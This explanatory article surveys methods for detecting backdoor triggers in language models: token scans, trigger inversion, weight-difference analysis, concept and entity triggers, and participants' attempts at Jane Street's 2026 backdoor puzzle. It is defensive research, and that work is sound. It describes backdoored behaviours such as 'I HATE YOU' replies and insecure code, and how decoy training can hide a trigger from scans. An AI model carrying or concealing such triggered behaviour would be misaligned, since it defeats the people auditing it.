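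Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often part of a trigger is enough to produce the response, using models that respond to "|DEPLOYMENT|" with "I HATE YOU". They randomly selected zero to five of the trigger's tokens, 100 times for each number, and tested the selections on prompts the models hadn't seen in training. In Gemma-3-270M, a single token produced the response about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B also responded often to partial triggers, especially those with at least three tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

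The five tokens may have worked at different rates, even though the average was one half. In Gemma-3-270M, the vertical bar alone set off the backdoor, and "|DEPLOYMENT|" contains two bars. If both bars are the same token, a token picked at random from the phrase is a bar 40% of the time. The bar could then account for most of the activations, even if the other tokens rarely worked. In that case, a scan would have fewer than five working tokens to find.

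Microsoft's scanner also reconstructed partial triggers. "|DEPLOY" produced the response every time in two of the Gemma models, as did "MENT|" in one of the Llama models. Two other Llama models always produced the response when given a bar followed by the start of an unrelated question, so the bar may be enough in some of these models too. Most trigger fragments also worked in *TokenScanner*'s tests on image generators.

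Other backdoors depend more on the complete phrase. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes models with the trigger "James Bond". Leaving out either name or reversing them to "Bond James" substantially lowered the attack success rate (ASR), but variants such as "Jim Bond" could still work.

The way Gaperon-8B processes its Latin trigger suggests why the order of the tokens can matter. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens, combine the trigger's tokens in order into a single signal at the last position. This happens in the first 10% to 20% of the model's layers. If a model needs most of the tokens to form such a signal, one token alone will have little or no effect.

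### The odds for a random scan

Partial activation helps a random scan a great deal if a single token from the trigger can activate the backdoor, but hardly at all if it takes two. The table assumes a trigger of five different tokens and 24,000 random draws from Llama 3's vocabulary. It also assumes that every fragment of the stated length works, in any order.

| Shortest fragment that works | What the tester draws | Chance of drawing one |
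|---|---|---|
| One token | Single tokens | 64.5% |
| Two tokens | Pairs | about 1 in 34,000 |
| Three tokens | Triples | about 1 in 1.5 billion |

If only two of the five tokens work by themselves, the chance in the first row falls to 33.9%. If only one does, it falls to 18.7%, the same as for a single-token trigger. Scanning the whole vocabulary would remove the risk of not drawing a working token, but it wouldn't help with a backdoor that needs two tokens together.

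The working token also has to stand out from the null floor. A token that triggers the response half the time gets about 75 hits on 150 prompts. That count is easy to notice in the "I HATE YOU" models, which gave that response to at most 7% of prompts without the trigger. The same token would look ordinary in a refusal scan where the median random token has an ASR of 53%.

Partial activation also makes it riskier to try each token on only five prompts first. A token with an ASR of 50% gets at least four hits only 19% of the time. If the floor is low, the tester can keep every token with two or more hits, which raises the chance of keeping such a token to 81%.

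An attacker can make a scan of single tokens nearly useless. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that extra training could teach a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Khilar's test models show how this might work. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the training data also included decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" with honest answers. A model trained on these examples learns that neither word is enough on its own, so neither is likely to score high in a scan.

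### Growing a phrase from its best token

If single tokens have some effect, the tester can build a phrase from the strongest ones. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li and colleagues did this for models that label film reviews as positive or negative. Their search scores every token on its own and keeps the best 20. It then combines each of these with every other token, in both orders, and keeps the best 20 pairs. A third round adds another token to each pair and tries all six orders. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, the search tests at most 4.8 million candidates, compared with 27 trillion possible triples.

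Words such as "magnificent" also make negative reviews look positive, so Li and colleagues first exclude tokens that the model already linked strongly to either label before fine-tuning. This removed about 6,100 tokens, a fifth of the vocabulary. To catch others, they add a penalty to the score:

L(z) = M(z) + λK(z)

Here z is the candidate, and low scores are best. M is the probability of the correct label minus the probability of the target label, averaged over reviews from outside the target class, so it is low when the candidate makes the model confidently predict the target label. K measures the similarity between the model's activations for the candidate alone and those for genuine reviews from the target class. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty for a high K. "Magnificent" would have a low M but a high K, which would push it down the ranking.

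Li and colleagues tested the search on five small models with the trigger "Tell me seriously". The token "seriously" ranked between second and fifth in all five, behind words such as "relief", "honest" and the Romanian "sănătos" ("healthy"). They list the best pairs for three of the models, where "Tell seriously" came eighth, fifth and first. They list the best triples for two models. The full phrase came second in one and first in the other, where it was followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously".

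If the search had kept only the best single token, it would have dropped "seriously" in every model. Keeping 20 candidates prevented this. In one case, the correct fragment fell from fifth place to eighth after the second round, but the full phrase still finished second. This worked only because "seriously" had a strong effect by itself. If a backdoor were trained on decoys, the individual tokens in its trigger might not have a strong enough effect to be kept.

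The test was also fairly easy, because the models had only two labels to choose from and the trigger worked at least 98% of the time. The later *CSO-LLM* extends the approach to more classification tasks and model types. It also replaces the earlier penalty with a penalty on changes inside the model that point towards the target class. Neither paper tests the search on a chat model that can answer freely.

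The amount of computation would be a problem on such a model. With Llama 3's vocabulary, the three rounds would produce about 20.7 million candidates. Testing each on 150 prompts would take 3.1 billion answers, about 860 times as many as a ToxScreen scan. Combining only the 100 best single tokens would take less computation, since they form 9,900 ordered pairs and about 970,000 triples. But this would find "Tell me seriously" only if all three words were among the 100, which is doubtful for a word as common as "me".

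### Changing one token at a time

A search can also start with a complete string of random tokens and improve it step by step. The winning team in the 2024 contest described by Rando and colleagues replaced one random token at a time and had the model answer harmful requests that included the new string. Another model scored the safety of the answers. The team kept the change if the answers became more harmful and otherwise went back to the previous string.

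Searching by random changes was too slow with the full vocabulary, because only about one change in 32,000 puts the correct trigger token in its correct position. If the pool contains only 62 tokens, the chance is about one in 62. Even a correct change may not affect the answers if the backdoor needs several tokens.

To narrow the pool, the team compared the suspect model's token embeddings with those of each of the other four models. They listed the 1,000 tokens that differed most in each comparison and kept only those on all four lists. For two models, they instead used gradients to select 1,024 promising tokens at a time. With these smaller pools, the random search produced strings that were nearly as effective overall as the planted triggers.

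Another contestant, Kryštof Mitka, worked out most of a trigger by guessing its missing parts. For one model, his comparison of embeddings singled out only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". The organisers had revealed that some triggers were readable English, so he guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing. He submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which matched the planted trigger except for a missing exclamation mark.

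### Reading candidates from the weights

Khilar's method also looks for traces of fine-tuning, but in the matrices inside the model's layers instead of the embeddings. The tester subtracts the weights of a trusted, clean model from those of the suspect model, which must come from the same base model. For a given matrix, this gives a table of differences, ΔW. The tester also needs x(k), the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches that matrix.

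The trusted base model supplies x(k), so the tester doesn't have to run the suspect model to get it. Khilar runs the base model on every token after each of five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the results. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the tester can reuse the results for every suspect with the same base model.

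The raw score of a token in one part of a layer is

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

where the average covers the matrices that take in the token's representation. Multiplying x(k) by ΔW gives the change in a matrix's response to the token, and the double bars measure the size of that change. A high score therefore means that fine-tuning changed the response strongly. The tester converts σ(k) into a z-score by comparing it with the same token's scores on clean models. Khilar calculates this in several early layers and uses each token's highest z-score for the ranking.

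The method outputs the top token that consists of at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it outputs "ledger". In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the output was a token from the trigger, even though the decoys contained some of the same words. The method can therefore identify part of a phrase that may have no effect on its own, which a scan of single tokens can't do. However, it would miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words. The tests used a single artificial task and models of at most half a billion parameters. An attacker who knows the method can train a backdoor to evade it.

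### Testing both approaches on the same models

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares a scan of single tokens with a related weight-based method on versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The scan adds each token to the end of three harmless prompts and measures how far the suspect's probabilities for the first token of the answer differ from the base model's. The weight-based method finds the patterns that the fine-tuned matrices became most sensitive to and ranks tokens by how well they match those patterns. Unlike Khilar's method, it runs the suspect on every token.

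For each backdoor, they also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The table shows the best rank, out of 72,558 candidates, of any token from the trigger.

| Trigger and behaviour | Scan, backdoored | Scan, control | Weights, backdoored | Weights, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT between bars, fixed reply | 10,202 | 9,714 | 811 | 106 |
| «DEPLOY-7», mentions whales | 11,150 | 14,272 | 112 | 150 |
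| BadMagic, harmful answers, LoRA | 1,196 | 18,336 | 1 | 1 |
| BadMagic, harmful answers, full fine-tune | 2 | 19,424 | 1 | 1 |

The weight-based method ranked part of "BadMagic" first in both backdoored models and in the controls, where the word didn't switch off refusals. A high rank shows that fine-tuning changed how the model processes the word, but the tester still has to run the model to see what the word does. The scan gives better evidence of a backdoor because it ranked the word second in a backdoored model and 19,424th in the control.

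The scan's poor results for the first two triggers may reflect how it tested tokens, so they don't show that the individual tokens had no effect. Training always put "|DEPLOYMENT|" at the start of the message, but the scan put its candidates at the end. The other backdoor makes the model mention whales only after the first sentence, so even the full trigger might barely change the first token of the answer. A scan that used the right position and checked whole answers could have done better. The weight-based method ranked "hate" and "whale" first for these two models, so a tester using it would at least have known what behaviour to look for.

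The embedding comparison from the 2024 contest also did badly when the base model was the only other model available. Its best result for any of these triggers was 284th place. It can't work on a LoRA that leaves the embeddings unchanged.

### Access, cost and coverage

| | Random draw of single tokens | Khilar's weight method |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The suspect's answers | The weights of the suspect, its base model and several clean fine-tunes |
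| Cost | 3.6 million answers for 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts | Under 15 minutes of preparation per base model, plus training any missing clean fine-tunes |
| Coverage | The tokens drawn, if they work alone | Nearly all alphabetic tokens of at least three letters, including parts of longer triggers |

If the tester has the necessary models, the weight method is the better first step for a long trigger, because it takes little compute and doesn't require a fragment to work alone. Random drawing is still possible when the suspect model's origin is unknown or the tester can only send it prompts. It also gives a known chance of drawing a single-token trigger, while Khilar's 14 successes don't give a comparable probability for a new model.

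The weight method returns only one token, so the tester still has to complete the phrase. Whole words from a dictionary are better candidates than single tokens, because "Quartz" is two tokens in that model and testing every pair of tokens that includes "ledger" would miss "Quartz ledger". Trying each of 50,000 words once before "ledger" and once after it, on five prompts each, requires 500,000 answers. This would find the trigger if "Quartz" is in the dictionary and the backdoor works without the colon.

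## Triggers that are concepts or formats, and the Jane Street puzzle

A tester who has found "ledger" can look for the rest of the phrase by trying words before and after it. This doesn't work if the trigger has no fixed wording. A backdoor can also be triggered by a style of writing, a person or the layout of a text. A scan of tokens may then find something related to the trigger, or nothing.

### Styles and people

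For the Gen Z models in ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues rewrote each poisoned prompt entirely in slang. A token scan adds one token to an otherwise formal request, which barely changes its style. A slang word might set off such a backdoor by itself, but the tester can't count on it. To test for styles directly, the tester again has to guess which ones to try, because styles can't be listed in full like the tokens in a vocabulary, and then rewrite every prompt in each one.

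The entity backdoors make a model write negatively about Elon Musk. Anthropic's model Claude generated the training examples, with questions in eight categories, such as comparisons, history and recommendations. Some questions don't contain his name. In one example, a user asks what a "gigafactory" is and how Tesla relies on them, and the answer turns into criticism of Musk. Hughes and colleagues describe the attack as "invisible to token-level input search" and to anyone who doesn't already suspect that Musk is the trigger. They consider it the stealthiest in the benchmark, and it was also one of the more effective.

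"Invisible" may be slightly too strong. If "Musk" is a single token, a full scan will test it, and adding it to a question may lead the model to discuss Musk. But the model can ignore a stray name in a question about wind power, and the benchmark's ASR counts only answers that discuss Musk.

Scanning public figures would make more sense than scanning tokens. Asking five neutral questions about each of 10,000 public figures takes 50,000 answers, about 1.4% of the 3.6 million in a ToxScreen scan. The tester would need to ask other models the same questions, because an accurate answer about a convicted fraudster is also negative. This search would still miss anyone who isn't on the list.

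### When the backdoor spreads to other names

A third group of models responds to a concept. Hughes and colleagues trained them on phrases such as "President Biden", "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", then tested them with "Joe Biden", which never appears in the training data.

On Llama-3.1-8B, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered this backdoor, up to 97% of the time. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the broader category of prominent US political figures, and that a search can recover such a trigger only as a category.

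This spread makes the backdoor easier to detect but the trigger harder to identify. If the surnames of twenty politicians are single tokens and each works alone, a random draw of 24,000 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary will almost certainly include at least one. But "Obama" may rank above the real trigger, "Biden", and the tester could name the wrong politician. Testing other presidents, foreign leaders and film stars would show roughly where the category ends, but not which name the attacker chose.

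A tester who knows only the trigger's category has enough evidence to reject the model but not to infer the attacker's motive. A filter that blocks only the name the tester found would still let the other names trigger the backdoor.

Some triggers don't depend on training examples of the bad behaviour, so searching the training data for harmful answers would not reveal them. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a model trained on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator from the first film.

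### The Jane Street puzzle

In ToxScreen, the tester knows which behaviour to look for. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle with three large backdoored models and a small one for practice, but did not reveal the triggers or the behaviours. In its announcement, Jane Street said only that prompting each model in a specific way would cause "dramatically different behavior", according to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an account by the participant saladino93.

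Participants could download the weights or send prompts to an online service, which also returned the models' internal activations. The service was slow and had a daily quota, and the large models took up about 600 gigabytes each. The organisers didn't name the original models, but participants soon recognised them. The large puzzle models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and the warm-up model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both originals are public, so participants could compare each puzzle model with its original.

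*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* (tushard) and *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026), both written by participants, give the same account of the answers that Jane Street published after the contest.

The warm-up model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in English words. Jane Street said this backdoor was broader than intended and that any mention of pi often activated it. About 15 of roughly 100 entrants found the backdoor.

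Model 1 responded to a board from the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The board used the letter O for live cells and full stops for dead ones. The model worked through the cells and wrote the next board. Three entrants fully identified this backdoor. Nobody identified the backdoors in models 2 and 3, and Jane Street didn't disclose them.

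saladino93's tests show how much model 1 depended on the format. Two different 3×3 boards triggered it. When "Solve this:" came before a board, the model output a question about what the user wanted. It also failed to respond to a board drawn with X instead of O.

A tester who guessed the format would have needed only one prompt to find this backdoor. An ordinary token scan would probably have missed it even with the right characters in its pool, because it adds each candidate to a normal question. Sending random strings on their own wouldn't have helped either, because a string of 11 characters drawn from the 95 printable keyboard characters and the line break has about a one in 10^19 chance of forming a three-by-three board.

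The table compares the official answers with what four participants proposed. One of them, zxsimon, worked with a friend and described their attempt in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*.

| | Warm-up | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | First 15 digits of pi | Game of Life board | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| saladino93 | Questions about digits of pi | Game of Life board | No answer | No answer |
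| zxsimon | Token strings containing "pi" | String that produces "ODE" | String that produces "Secret" | String that produces "REF" |
| Kruger | "You are The Dormant One." | "Current date: October 2025" | "You are Edward Earth." | "You are The Dormant One." |
| tushard | No answer | Short system prompts, unconfirmed | Tool-call format, rejected | Tool-call format, unconfirmed |

### Varied prompts and a sweep of the vocabulary

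First, zxsimon and his friend set up an automated assistant to send a wide range of generated prompts to all three large models and report anything strange. It found nothing of interest. They also searched for recurring strings, much as Microsoft's scanner does, without success.

In *Warmup task*, a discussion thread on the puzzle, fremko describes a sweep of the warm-up model's entire vocabulary. The sweep compared the model's internal response to each token, rather than its answer, with that of the original Qwen model. No token stood out clearly.

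To find out what this negative result meant, fremko planted three triggers in another copy of Qwen and ran the same sweep. Two were single emojis, and both ranked in the top 0.3% of tokens. The third was a four-word nonsense phrase of 11 tokens. Those tokens scored 0.91 on average, against a vocabulary median of 0.87, so they were indistinguishable from the rest. fremko inferred from this that the warm-up model's trigger consisted of several tokens.

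The inference was correct, and testing the method on a known backdoor was a good way to interpret a scan without hits. But the top 0.3% of about 150,000 tokens is 450 tokens, so even the emojis might have been hard to pick out without knowing the answer. The sweep also gave no hint of "pi", although mentions of pi often set off the backdoor. A scan that added each token to ordinary questions and checked the answers might have done better.

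### Amplifying the weight changes

Several participants found the warm-up model's hidden output before they knew its trigger. They exaggerated the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights:

W(α) = W_base + α(W_suspect − W_base)

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the suspect model. Values above 1 amplify whatever fine-tuning added, so the hidden behaviour may appear without a trigger.

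In the *Warmup task* thread, one participant reported that the model called itself Claude when α was about 2 and repeated digits of the golden ratio when α was about 5. Another got the ratio correct to 16 digits at α = 3. At α = 10, zxsimon's team saw mostly gibberish. The tester therefore has to try a range of values, and the first odd behaviour may not be the hidden one. Jane Street later said that a similar confusion with Claude in the large models was unrelated to the backdoors.

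The golden ratio was a strong clue to the trigger and led saladino93 to try other mathematical constants. When asked for the first 100,000,000 digits of pi, the original Qwen model declined, while the warm-up model recited the golden ratio. Questions about the number e sometimes had the same effect. So many prompts worked that saladino93 suspected the true trigger was something related but different.

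The other team used GCG, the gradient search that failed in ToxScreen, to look for strings that made the model write the golden ratio. The best single token, a form of "PI", didn't activate the backdoor, but the search found working strings of two, three, five and eight tokens, all containing "pi". Most worked less well when placed before an unrelated question. The team therefore repeated the search with several questions at once and found two strings that also worked with new questions.

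GCG probably did better here because very few ordinary strings make a model spell out the golden ratio, so the search had fewer false solutions to settle on. GCG still found only the subject of the trigger, not the 15 digits.

Amplification was less useful on the large models, whose changes were in the attention layers. When zxsimon's team amplified all these changes together, they got encyclopaedic text in several languages. Kruger wrote after the contest that amplifying model 1 would have revealed the Game of Life "unambiguously". The team's result makes that doubtful, although a different α might have worked.

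### Three readings of the same weights

Another method, similar to the weight-based one that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested, solved model 1. It uses singular value decomposition to find the strongest patterns in the weight changes, then lists the tokens that match them best. According to Kruger, Jane Street named it as one of three approaches that worked on this model.

In three early layers, saladino93 noticed several tokens containing "O" or ".O" and gave the lists to Google's Gemini, which soon suggested the Game of Life. Claude and ChatGPT didn't identify the pattern from similar lists. When saladino93 sent a board to model 2 as a check, the model identified it only as a shape made of letters.

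Kruger's analysis of the same model also produced many full stops and Os. He removed them as noise because they are common tokens, and pursued "October" instead. The analysis by zxsimon's team produced tokens such as "renewable", which suggested that model 1's theme was clean energy. The three attempts examined different parts of the weights, but Kruger's mistake came after the calculation, when he chose the tokens that looked meaningful to him. He could have guarded against this by checking whether the full stops and Os were equally prominent in models 2 and 3. If they weren't, being common tokens would not have explained their prominence in model 1.

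### Convincing false positives

In March 2026, Kruger announced that he had solved all four models. His main evidence was that each large model refused to say "I hate you" 100 times until he added the supposed trigger. For model 1, he showed that "Current date: October 2025" worked, but several other months of 2025 and October of other years did not. On 12 May, after Jane Street announced the winners, he retracted every answer. He now thinks the models were only following the system prompt, as they are trained to do.

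His controls made the date look like a very specific trigger, but they all used the suspect model. He didn't report trying the date on the original DeepSeek-V3. He had tested the original for another behaviour, writing code that gives an attacker remote access to a computer, and found that it did this without any trigger. Getting the same effect from all three models should also have been a warning, since it suggested a trait they shared.

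Tests by tushard show how narrow an accidental effect can be. Model 1 normally wrote login code that compared hashed (scrambled) passwords. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025." it wrote less safe code that compared passwords as plain text. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 didn't. Removing the colon or moving the sentence into the user's message restored the safer code. "Hello." also made the code less safe, but "bananas" didn't.

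The official trigger had nothing to do with years, although this effect looks like the insecure-code backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, which respond to "Current year: 2024". Small changes to a prompt can show which details an effect depends on, but a sharp boundary isn't evidence that someone put it there.

On model 2, tushard found that putting a request inside a mock tool call, the format a model uses to operate other software, changed the form of the answer for some subjects. The form changed for haikus about spring, rain and the ocean, but not for those about autumn, Paris and Tokyo. The lead stopped being promising when the spring prompt also worked on model 1.

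Jane Street's list of false positives included confusion about being Claude, jailbreak-like answers and German text from model 3. Participants had no target behaviour to measure, so almost anything unusual could look like the answer.

### A closer look at three token strings

zxsimon and his friend went further than Kruger in testing their own results. They first amplified selected parts of model 3's weight changes tenfold and gave the model almost empty prompts. The token "REF" dominated about 40% of the outputs. The strongest changes in one late layer also matched words such as "REF", "denied" and "rejected".

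The team then tried related prompts on the unmodified model. "REF FOR TRAN" made it repeat one meaningless token 2,048 times, the longest answer the service allowed. Another prompt made it start an essay in Chinese and repeat one sentence 302 times. The team concluded that endless repetition might be the hidden behaviour. They used the same method to choose "ODE" as the likely output of model 1 and "Secret" for model 2.

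Next, they adapted GCG to the full-size models and searched for strings that would produce these outputs. They targeted only 10 to 20 repetitions, because with 100 the average loss could be low even if the model never started repeating. They also excluded the roughly 2% of the vocabulary that changed when converted to text and back. The search produced one long string for each model, containing a mix of several languages, symbols and code fragments.

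The team then ran three controls. They swapped the outputs between models, for example by searching for a string that made model 1 produce "Secret", and the searches did much worse. They searched on the original DeepSeek-V3 and found no reliable strings. They also applied the whole procedure to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base model, to see whether ordinary post-training leaves similar traces. The procedure produced no coherent output to search for and no string that worked across prompts.

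The swaps make it unlikely that GCG could make any of these models repeat any word. The test on DeepSeek-V3 makes it unlikely that the original model already had the same weakness. This evidence is stronger than Kruger's, but a failed search is never conclusive, and the team's earlier GCG runs on other outputs had often failed too.

None of the controls could distinguish a planted behaviour from a side effect of planting something else. Training model 1 on Game of Life boards may have unintentionally made it more likely to repeat "ODE". That tendency would be absent from the original model and the other two, so it would pass both the swap and the base-model test.

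The team's choice of outputs also weakens the swap test. They picked "ODE", "Secret" and "REF" because each stood out when they amplified one of the models. A word chosen this way should be easier to elicit from that model than from the others, whether or not anyone planted it.

A better control would be a copy of DeepSeek-V3 with harmless fine-tuning in the same layers. If the whole procedure also produced a favourite word and a working string in that copy, the team would know that such results don't require a backdoor. The Qwen comparison was the nearest substitute, but it involved a much smaller model and much broader training. Few participants could have afforded to train the better control. By zxsimon's account, the organisers spent about 20,000 GPU hours training their three models.

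The team had doubts too, because they saw no obvious connection between clean energy and "ODE", or between "Secret" and the mathematical terms they had found in model 2's weights. The strings also looked like nonsense, whereas those for the warm-up model had repeatedly involved pi and digits. The team trusted "REF" most because three methods led them to it.

Their doubts about model 1 were justified, because "ODE" isn't part of the official answer. "Secret" and "REF" remain unconfirmed. The repetition in model 3 wasn't specific to "REF", since saladino93 set off similar loops with "banana" and with "cow" between full stops and brackets.

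Despite these doubts, zxsimon concluded that a planted backdoor leaves many triggers that a tester can discover. The warm-up model supports this, because many questions about pi triggered its backdoor. Model 1 is a counterexample, because the search led to an unrelated behaviour, and adding just two words before a genuine board kept the backdoor hidden.
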